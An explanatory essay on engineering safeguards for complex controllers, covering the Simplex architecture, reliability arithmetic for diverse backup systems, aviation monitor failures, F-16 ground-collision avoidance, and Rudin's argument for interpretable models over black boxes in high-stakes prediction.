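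### How the Simplex architecture works

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed the best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture. Sha (2001) summed up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, in which a complex component may act only while a simpler, verified component checks it and can take over.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture's three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A safe controller uses simple, well-understood methods and may do no more than stop the machine. A safety monitor checks the machine's state and determines which controller is in charge.

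An engineer often can't tell whether a complex controller's command is the best one, as Sha points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. It is easier to tell whether the machine could still recover after carrying it out. A Simplex system therefore repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The safety monitor works out the worst state that the command could leave the machine in by the next check.
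3. If the safe controller could recover from that state, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one.
4. If the safe controller could not recover, it takes over immediately.
5. Once the machine is well away from danger, the monitor can return control to the complex controller.

Suppose a neural network is driving a car towards a wall at 10 metres per second. The safe controller can only brake, which slows the car by 5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is:

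stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 100 ÷ 10 = 10 metres

At this speed the car can recover from any point more than 10 metres from the wall, but the monitor has to switch to the safe controller before the car gets that close. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the network can accelerate the car at 3 metres per second squared, the car might travel another metre and reach 10.3 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 10.6 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch when the wall is still about 11.6 metres away.

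For most machines this region is harder to calculate. Nesti and colleagues tried Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. They calculated a region in which the safe controller is certain to rebalance the pole. Their method never overestimates this region, so any error makes the monitor switch too early. They also tried Simplex on a small rover, where they used limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles instead of a full calculation. On both machines, the safe controller prevented failures that the neural network would have caused.

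Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable, so the monitor should not hand back control as soon as the danger has passed.

According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed could occur. Nesti and colleagues ran both controllers on one chip but isolated them from each other, so that a crash or cyberattack on the neural network's side would not stop the safe controller.

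The complex part can be a person. In one of Sha's examples, a patient recovering from surgery presses a button to get more morphine from a pump. Nobody can verify a patient's behavior, so the pump has to stay safe whatever the patient does. Sha also describes the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. Sha calls the second controller simple because engineers had used those control laws for more than 25 years and understood them well. By that standard, a program is simple if little about it remains unverified, so AI agents that can prove programs correct may let designers use more capable backups.

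### One simple backup or three full versions?

A designer could instead build several complete versions of the complex part and let them vote. Sha's *Simplicity to Control Complexity* compares the two approaches under three assumptions: complex software is harder to make reliable, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every project has a limited budget.

If a program fails at a constant average rate, λ, its chance of running for a time t without failing is e^(−λt). Sha assumes that this rate is proportional to the program's complexity, C, and inversely proportional to the effort spent on it, E. With a constant, k, the rate is λ = kC/E, so the program's reliability is:

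R = e^(−kCt/E)

Suppose a part with C = 1 and E = 1 runs for ten years on average before it fails, so k is 0.1 per year. A second unit of effort would cut the failure rate to 0.05 per year, but a third would cut it only to 0.033. This fits the assumption that the last bugs are the hardest to find.

The following designs all have the same total budget:

| Design | Calculation | Chance of no failure in a year |
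|---|---|---|
| One version | e^(−0.1) | 0.905 |
| Three versions with a third of the budget each, and a majority vote | 3r² − 2r³, where r = e^(−0.3) | 0.833 |
| One version with half the budget, and a backup one-tenth as complex with the other half | 1 − (1 − e^(−0.2)) × (1 − e^(−0.02)) | 0.996 |

Voting makes things worse here because each version gets a third of the effort and so fails three times as often. The design with a backup fails only if both parts fail. The complex part fails in 18.1% of years and the backup in 2.0%, so both fail in about 0.4% of years.

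These results assume that the parts fail independently and that the voter or switch is perfect. The perfect switch accounts for much of the improvement. Even with a backup as complex as the main part, switching cuts the chance of failure from 9.5% for a single version to 3.3% (a reliability of 0.967). Making the backup simple cuts it further, to 0.4%. If the switch misses one in ten of the main part's failures, the chance of failure rises to about 2.1%, six times as high. The switch therefore deserves as much care as the backup, although the model's budget includes nothing for it.

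Sha chose the formula because it fits the assumptions, but a different formula could change the ranking. If halving the failure rate took four times the effort instead of twice, the three versions would score 0.932, higher than the single version. The simple backup would still score highest, at 0.998.

The 0.996 is also only the chance that the machine stays safe. Because the complex part gets half the budget, its chance of working all year falls from 90.5% to 81.9%, and the machine relies on its backup more often. Sha gives the example of power steering, which has a mechanical backup so that the driver can still steer if the power fails, though it takes more strength.

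### Why separately written programs fail together

Language models have made it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of the same program. If each of three versions gets as much effort as a single version would, instead of a third of it, Sha's model gives a one-year reliability of 0.975. However, the advantage over a single version doesn't last. After 15 years without repairs, the voting system would have only a 13% chance of still working, compared with 22% for a single version, because at least two of its three versions would probably have failed by then.

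These figures still assume that the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program examined simulated radar signals and determined whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

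Six of the programs never failed, and the other 21 each gave correct results in more than 99% of the tests. Yet on some tests as many as eight programs failed at once. Even if all 21 had failed 1% of the time, independent failures would cause eight to fail on the same test only about once in 50,000 repetitions of the whole experiment.

Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately on the same hard problem make the same mistakes. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. Program versions written by a single AI model, or by models with similar training data, could share even more mistakes.

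Suppose a protection system uses two programs, and 1% of the situations it faces are hard. Each program fails in 10% of the hard situations and never in the others, so each fails once in 1,000 situations overall. If the failures were independent, the programs would fail together once in a million situations. Because both fail only in hard situations, they fail together in 1% × 10% × 10% of all situations, or once in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. A second program still helps, but engineers seldom know how much, because they would have to know how often the same situations are hard for both.

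### Why Sizewell B's simple system is easier to assess

The two shutdown systems at Sizewell B suggested a way around this problem. Nobody could credibly claim that the primary system's long program was free of faults, so that system was required to have a probability of failure on demand of no more than one in 1,000. The hard-wired secondary system is so much simpler that it might have no design faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) showed how to use that possibility in a calculation.

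Let pA be the chance that the complex system fails when the reactor needs to shut down. Let pB be the chance that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that it contains a design fault that would make it fail in at least one such situation. The reactor shuts down if the complex system works, and it also shuts down if the simple system is perfect. Both systems can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect simple system always fails when the complex one does, which gives:

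probability that both fail ≤ pA × pB

If pA is 0.001 and pB is 0.01, the protection fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

They can multiply the two numbers because pB concerns how the engineers built the simple system, not what happens on a particular day. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain this with two urns in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (2017). The first urn holds a ball for every situation in which the reactor might need to shut down, and the ball is black if the complex system can't handle that situation. The second holds a ball for every version of the simple system that its engineers might have produced, and the ball is black if that version is imperfect. Building the simple system is like drawing a ball from the second urn, and a later emergency is like drawing one from the first. Neither draw affects the other, so the chance that both balls are black is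 the product of the chances for each draw.

The argument doesn't work for two systems that both fail occasionally, because both face the same emergency, and a hard one makes both more likely to fail. Suppose one system fails once in 1,000 demands and the other once in 100. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 100,000 demands. But if every situation that causes the better system to fail also causes the other to fail, they fail together once in 1,000 demands, and the second system adds no protection.

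The argument also applies only to situations that both systems are designed to handle. The secondary system at Sizewell B protects only against the more likely faults, so in a rarer emergency the reactor may depend on the primary system alone, with its limit of one failure in 1,000.

### Why uncertainty spoils the simple product

In practice nobody knows pA or pB exactly, and the same discovery can change an engineer's estimate of both. If the complex system fails a test, for instance, the engineer may suspect that its designers misunderstood the reactor and that the simple system's designers misunderstood it in the same way.

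Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that everyone understood the reactor correctly:

| | Chance | pA | pB | pA × pB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They understood it | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| They misunderstood it | 10% | 0.0091 | 0.091 | 0.00083 |
| Average | | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.000083 |

The averages of pA and pB are the same as before, and multiplying them gives 0.00001. But the average of the products is about eight times as high, because both systems are likely to be bad in the same case.

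Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term, C, for the chance of a problem that affects both systems:

probability that both fail ≤ C + pA × pB

They suggest a value of 0.00001 for C, the limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for claims about common-cause failures. That raises the result for Sizewell's figures from one in 100,000 to one in 50,000. But C has to be large enough to cover whatever worries the engineer, and in the example above it would have to be about 0.00007.

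This shared term limits the benefit of improving the two systems. Reducing both pA and pB to 0.0001 makes their product one in 100 million, but with the suggested value of C the result is still about one in 100,000. Money for further improvements may then be better spent on checking the assumptions that both systems share.

Estimating pB is difficult too. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for a very simple system backed by strong evidence, such as a formal proof and a long run of failure-free tests. A single failure during final testing disproves the claim of perfection, and they say engineers must then replace the whole system. But even a very long run of successful tests can't distinguish a perfect system from one that fails extremely rarely.

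Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means failing so rarely that the difference hardly matters. In their example, a reactor needs its shutdown system twice a year for 50 years, and a system that fails once in 10,000 demands would have a 99% chance of handling all 100 demands without a failure. But their formula adds this failure rate to the bound. With Sizewell's figures, the bound becomes about one in 9,000, far weaker than the one in 100,000 that true perfection allows. The simple system would have to fail less than about once in a million demands to keep most of the benefit.

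### A safeguard for F-16 pilots

Fighter aircraft provide some of the best field evidence that a safeguard can take over successfully. Pilots can fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate too closely on a target. The US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since late 2014. Auto GCAS is structured much like Simplex, with the pilot as the complex controller.

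Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system waits until the last instant, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override it.

The last instant at which a pull-up can still avoid the ground depends on the aircraft's state, as it did for the car approaching a wall. An aircraft diving at 250 metres per second and an angle of 30 degrees loses about 210 metres of height during a steady 5g pull-up. At 60 degrees it loses about 750 metres. A banked aircraft also needs height for the time it takes to roll level. Waiting until the last instant lets pilots fly low on purpose without interference.

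Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, though this count is undated and may now be higher. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also reports 12 F-16s saved, plus three F-22s. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart and would almost certainly have died without the system.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying into the ground, and says that the system can prevent 98% of those deaths. The laboratory helped develop the system, so its estimate is not independent. A list of saves also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any needless pull-ups. But an unconscious pilot in a dive would probably not have survived without the system.

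More militaries are adopting Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported that Israel's F-16s would soon have it too. Lockheed Martin will supply the system for tens of millions of dollars, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026).

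Auto GCAS has a simple task, with one danger to avoid and one way to avoid it. But its software is not especially simple, and Lockheed Martin itself describes the algorithms as complex. The system also has an advantage over a self-driving car, because mountains don't move and engineers can map them in advance.

### Can a simple monitor check what a neural network sees?

A self-driving car has to detect obstacles that are not on any map, usually with a neural network. If the network misses a parked lorry, a monitor that relies on the network's list of obstacles will miss it too. Perception Simplex therefore gives the monitor a separate obstacle detector, a conventional geometric program that groups lidar points into objects. Engineers can prove when that program will detect an obstacle, which they cannot do for a large neural network.

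Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe this earlier system and extend it. The guarantee covers any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance from the car:

height ≥ k × distance + b

The values of k and b depend on the sensor and the program. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, for example, the system is certain to detect an obstacle half a metre tall within 30 metres. A car that slows by 5 metres per second every second can stop in that distance from about 62 kilometres per hour, ignoring any delay. For an obstacle only 30 centimetres tall, the guaranteed distance falls to 10 metres and the safe speed to 36 kilometres per hour. The car can go faster, but then it is not guaranteed to stop in time.

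When Perception Simplex detects a dangerous obstacle that the network has missed, it can only trigger a full stop, which is unsafe in some places. It also has no information about where the lanes are, so it may stop for a vehicle safely parked in the next lane.

Synergistic Simplex is designed to reduce these needless stops by letting the two sides exchange information. The safety side can report an obstacle to the network's side and request a new route. The car follows the new route if it passes the safety check and brakes otherwise. The safety side can also use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. It then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

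Safety engineers normally forbid a verified component to use information from a neural network. Bansal and colleagues prove that doing so preserves the component's original guarantee if the information is independent of obstacle detection. The component must not take anything from the network that the network uses to find obstacles, such as a cleaned-up version of the sensor data, because one fault in it could make both miss an obstacle.

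They tested the lane information in a driving simulator, in clear daylight with no traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's driving on an empty road and replayed it with an obstacle present. Each design had ten runs in each situation:

| Design | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed past an obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 10 |
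| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

Both safeguards prevented every collision. With an obstacle in the next lane, Synergistic Simplex finished seven routes instead of one, although it took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the network alone. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither safeguard finished a route, because each run ended once the car had stopped. In a separate simulator, Bansal and colleagues tested requests for a new route, and the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both kinds of communication in one system.

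The tests and the guarantee assume that obstacles don't move towards or across the car's path, that the sensors work, and that the network identifies the lanes correctly. They therefore don't cover a child running into the road. Bansal and colleagues compare relying on the lane estimate to assuming that the brakes work, since a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway. This argument is reasonable when only the lane estimate is wrong, but weaker when the network also misses an obstacle.

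Their own formulas give the added risk in that case. Suppose that a wrong lane estimate causes an accident 10% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time if nothing intervenes, and a wrong lane estimate misleads the safety side half the time. If both faults occur together, the chance of an accident is 91% with no safeguard, 10% with Perception Simplex and about 50% with Synergistic Simplex. How much this matters depends on how often the two faults coincide. That might be fairly often, because both estimates come from the same network and sensors, and glare or an unfamiliar road could affect both.

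*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the final layer of protection for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. The paper sets out a research agenda, and the simulator results above show that much work remains even for stationary obstacles.

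### How a safety monitor can fail

Aviation guidelines already rely heavily on monitors. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a manufacturer can meet the highest standard of assurance by combining a main system built to a lower standard with a monitor built to the highest. This saves a great deal of work on the complex main system, but it makes mistakes in the monitor more serious.

A monitor may depend on the same faulty sensor as the system it checks. Suppose a complex system behaves dangerously once in 1,000 hours and its monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect. By Littlewood and Rushby's reasoning, the two together fail no more than about once in a million hours. If they share a sensor that gives dangerously wrong readings once in 100,000 hours, the rate becomes eleven times as high, and almost all the failures come from the sensor. The software that processes the readings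 can cause the same problem. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which a poor algorithm failed to reject false spikes in the angle-of-attack data.

A monitor may also be unable to detect some kinds of failure. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, studied an AI model that estimates how full a car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. A simple monitor checks the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the estimate before the battery overheats uncontrollably. But the estimate may also get stuck at a plausible value or be consistently slightly wrong, and Skoglund and colleagues rely partly on the AI component to detect such faults. They warn that unless a monitor can intervene in every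 kind of failure, the complex part remains partly responsible for safety. Engineers then still have to verify some of it.

A monitor can also create danger by intervening needlessly, and it has many chances to do so. One that checks a car ten times a second makes 36 million checks in 1,000 hours. If it raises a false alarm once in a million checks, it will stop the car 36 times for no reason. A false alarm that only turns on a warning light does little harm, so designers can tolerate more of those than false alarms that make the car brake on a busy road.

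On American Airlines flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor intervened needlessly and made an emergency worse. The aircraft, an Airbus A300, had stalled and was rolling violently. The monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, so it reset part of the electronics, which blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor met its specification, but its designers had not allowed for an aircraft that really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby concluded that this was probably the wrong place for such a monitor, because no better test of the data seemed possible with the equipment available.

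Designers who try to prevent false alarms may suppress a real one. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its four engines stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but the computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send commands to the pumps. A separate monitor measured the fuel level and could have warned the crew, but the warning system used its signal only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers normally had better information. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Investigators recommended that the monitor always be able to trigger the warning. Littlewood and Rushby suggested that it also check how fuel is distributed among the tanks. This check could have revealed the problem much earlier and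 would be unlikely to cause false alarms.

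## Should the AI model itself be simple?

Putting a safeguard around a complex model doesn't make the model easier to understand. The alternative is an interpretable model, a learned model whose whole calculation a person can follow. Interpretable models are often nearly as accurate as complex ones on data that fits in a table, such as medical records, but they are far less accurate on images and language. People may also miss a model's mistakes even when they can follow its calculation.

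### Models that fit on an index card

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice. The model predicts whether police will arrest a person within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
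3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

No expert wrote these rules. A program called CORELS found them in records from Broward County, Florida, by searching for the list with the lowest value of:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if that reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

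A points score is about as easy to follow. One of Rudin's examples estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. It gives a person one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least five, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point from anyone aged 40 or over. The risk is then:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1 − score))

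A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73%.

A neural network multiplies and adds numbers. A language model with ten billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, does roughly ten billion multiplications for each token. A person doing one multiplication per second would need more than 300 years to work through a single token, and would learn little from doing so, because a single parameter seldom means anything by itself.

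### Rudin's case against black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models. The usual alternative is to keep a model that nobody can follow, called a black box, and add a second model that imitates and explains it. A second model that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases misrepresents it in the other 10%.

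Even a perfect imitation may use different inputs from the original model. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple imitation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race. It may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, so an imitation that uses race can still match its scores.

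Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error in a form is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. For the rule list, which needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences, it is about 3%. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The rule list ignores it too, but anyone reading the list can see that.

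The rule list and COMPAS were about equally accurate on the Florida data. That is weak evidence against neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. Her work on New York's power grid is more relevant. On a fixed set of records about electrical failures, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1%. Readable models helped her team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

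Rudin suggests that governments could ban a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This rule is easier to defend because it would show how much accuracy the black box adds without forcing anyone to give up that accuracy.

### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

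Many different models may fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Researchers now define the Rashomon set as:

all models with error ≤ lowest error + θ

Here θ is the loss of accuracy the user will accept, such as one percentage point. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model people can understand.

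The argument works best when the outcomes are noisy, meaning that chance partly determines them. Two patients with identical records may fare differently, for example, so no model can predict both correctly. Suppose a complex model is wrong in 5% of cases and a simple one in 8%, and random events then reverse a share ρ of the outcomes. Each model's error becomes:

new error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × old error

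| Outcomes reversed | Complex model's error | Simple model's error | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 3.0 |
| 20% | 23.0% | 24.8% | 1.8 |
| 40% | 41.0% | 41.6% | 0.6 |

If θ is two percentage points, the simple model is outside the Rashomon set when the outcomes have no noise, but inside it when noise randomly flips 20% of them.

Noise also makes complex models harder to train. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noise increases the variation in a model's measured error, so a flexible model is more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. An analyst who checks the model on fresh data will notice this and choose a simpler type of model. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the best decision trees (branching sets of yes-or-no questions) became shallower. In a simpler family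 of models, a larger share usually performs almost as well as the best one. The team proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed it in 19 datasets.

Noisy data alone does not ensure that an accurate simple model exists. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds the condition that simple models must be able to approximate the complex ones well. Finding the simple model can also be a hard computing problem, although CORELS solved the Florida example in under a minute. The argument from noise does not extend to imitating an already trained black box. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that such a model's outputs contain no noise, so a simpler imitation will generally lose accuracy.

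Models in a Rashomon set are equally accurate overall but can treat individuals differently. Two models that each misclassify 10% of people can disagree on up to 20% of people. Choosing between them on accuracy alone therefore leaves it largely to chance which people are misclassified. A user who can read the models has a better basis for choosing.

### The asthma pattern in a pneumonia model

In a mid-1990s hospital project, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. But a less accurate system learned rules that people could read, and reading them revealed that the system predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

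Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and that care worked so well. A model that used this pattern to send them home would have put them in great danger.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also have received extra care, so a network could have classed them as low-risk too. The researchers chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, although it was much less accurate than the networks on one dataset.

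Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem in 2015 with data on 14,199 patients. They used an additive model, which draws one curve for each measurement and adds up the heights:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

The additive model also included ten terms that each combine two measurements, each of which a doctor can read as a coloured map. The measure of accuracy was AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The additive model scored 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression.

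The additive model had also learned the asthma pattern, but a doctor could see the term and delete or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause.

Correcting the asthma term could make the model score worse in testing, because the test data contains the same pattern. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) notes that the uncorrected model suits a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under existing care. A doctor, however, needs to know what would happen without that care. The model met its specification, which was to predict deaths in the records, but it took a person who knew medicine to recognise that doctors needed a different prediction.

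### When a readable model makes people less careful

Those researchers had time to study a model before anyone used it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether readable models also help people who use them for one decision after another. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

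In the first experiment, the model predicted an apartment's price from either two features or eight. Some people saw how it calculated the price, and others saw only the result. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed. Another group had no model.

People who saw how the two-feature model calculated its prices were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better, on average, if they had simply accepted the model's price.

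The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so their price was far too high. People who could see that calculation corrected the price less than people who could not:

| Experiment | People recruited | Effect of showing the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 1,250 | Smaller corrections (p = 0.003) |
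| Prices divided by ten | 750 | Smaller corrections (p < 0.001) |
| People guessed before they saw the model | 1,000 | No clear difference (p = 0.85) |
| No warning about the odd apartment | 397 | Smaller corrections (p < 0.001) |
| Warning about the odd apartment | 403 | No clear difference (p = 0.996) |

The last two rows are halves of the fourth experiment. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if showing the calculation had no effect. The test statistics imply that the clear differences were roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, which is small to moderate.

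Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. The warning removed the effect, which fits that explanation. The experiments tested members of the public on one simple task, so doctors or engineers might behave differently.

The researchers themselves benefited from a readable model. They saw that it gave bathrooms a large weight, and used this to design an apartment it would get wrong. The same kind of inspection exposed the asthma pattern. So a hospital might have specialists study the whole model before use, while the doctor at the bedside sees a prediction and a warning if the patient is unusual. Such a warning can also be added to a black-box model.

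### How much accuracy simple models give up

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the best recent comparison of methods for tables of data, a continuously updated benchmark. The benchmark covers 51 real prediction tasks and rates methods by Elo, the chess rating system. A method rated 400 points above another should win on about ten datasets for each one it loses.

The strongest methods are now tabular foundation models. These are neural networks that developers train in advance on many other tables, often artificial ones. The user supplies a new table with known outcomes, and the network predicts the missing ones without further training. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one such network, reproduces the leaderboard from October 2026:

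| Method | Elo | Gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM, a large set of decision trees | 1,411 | 17% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model | 1,254 | 21% |
| Linear model | 988 | 34% |

The right-hand column shows how much lower, on average, the error of the best method for each dataset is. The additive model is closely related to the one Caruana and colleagues used. Its Elo implies it would lose to Kumo-Tabular on about 98% of datasets and to LightGBM on about 71%.

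Elo measures how often a method wins, and the margins can be small. The benchmark scores yes-or-no predictions by AUC, so if an additive model has an AUC of 0.900, a method with 21% less error has an AUC of 0.921. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a similar gap, with 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model. It concludes, against Rudin, that a black box with explanations is a good combination, because on its data the explanations captured most of what the readable model would have shown.

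These results weaken one of Rudin's claims. In 2025 she wrote that very complex neural networks had not made noticeable progress on many noisy problems and could not do so. Such networks now lead a benchmark of real prediction tasks that excludes data from deterministic formulas. But an average over 51 datasets doesn't show that they win on the noisiest ones, and an AUC lead of 0.02 may matter less to a hospital than the chance to find another pattern like the asthma one.

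The medical evidence is mixed. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and their additive model scored 0.783, nearly the same as the best complex method they tried. More sophisticated complex methods are not always better than less sophisticated ones. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), an older foundation model, TabPFNv2, beat the decision-tree method XGBoost on small diabetes and heart-disease datasets, but scored 0.773 against XGBoost's 0.819 on MIMIC, a large collection of intensive-care records.

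Foundation models may have particular difficulty with data from new hospitals. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested models on 142 datasets, including some where the test cases came from places or people absent from the training data. The open foundation models available in June 2026 did well on most tables of up to 100,000 rows, but they did worse than older methods on the datasets with new places or people and on very large datasets. By October, newer foundation models led the benchmark overall.

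Choosing among simple models takes some work too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models and short mathematical formulas usually did best at predicting quantities, but no method was reliably best at yes-or-no questions.

Even a model that researchers call interpretable may be hard to read. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the curves in additive models are often so irregular that a practitioner cannot check them against expert knowledge. Koike replaces them with smooth bumps that each depend on two measurements. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models with one curve per measurement, and close in accuracy to additive models that also combine pairs of measurements.

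### Images and language

Simple models work on tables partly because somebody has already extracted the useful information from the raw data. In the pneumonia data, people had read the chest X-rays and recorded findings such as a collapsed lung. A model that starts from the image has only the brightness of each pixel, and a rule about one pixel is useless because the lung may be slightly further to the left in the next image.

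Noise also does less to help simple models here. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so chance does not limit a model's accuracy, and better models can keep improving. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate vision and language for this reason. There are exceptions, such as handwritten digits, which almost any method can recognise.

Engineers can still make part of a vision model readable. Rudin describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a known sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. A person can check which parts it compared, but a large neural network still calculates how similar they are. Nobody has found anything like a three-rule list that can translate a paragraph or answer a medical question in ordinary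 language.

### How a short program produces a complicated system

The program that creates a neural network can be very short. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, published in 2023, defines a language model in about 300 lines and trains it in another 300. The program can reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Changing a few settings produces a model more than ten times as large without making the program longer.

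Most of the complexity comes from the training text. The program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to predict the next word better, and patterns in the text end up in the parameters. An engineer could verify that all 600 lines of the program work as intended and still not know what the finished model will do.

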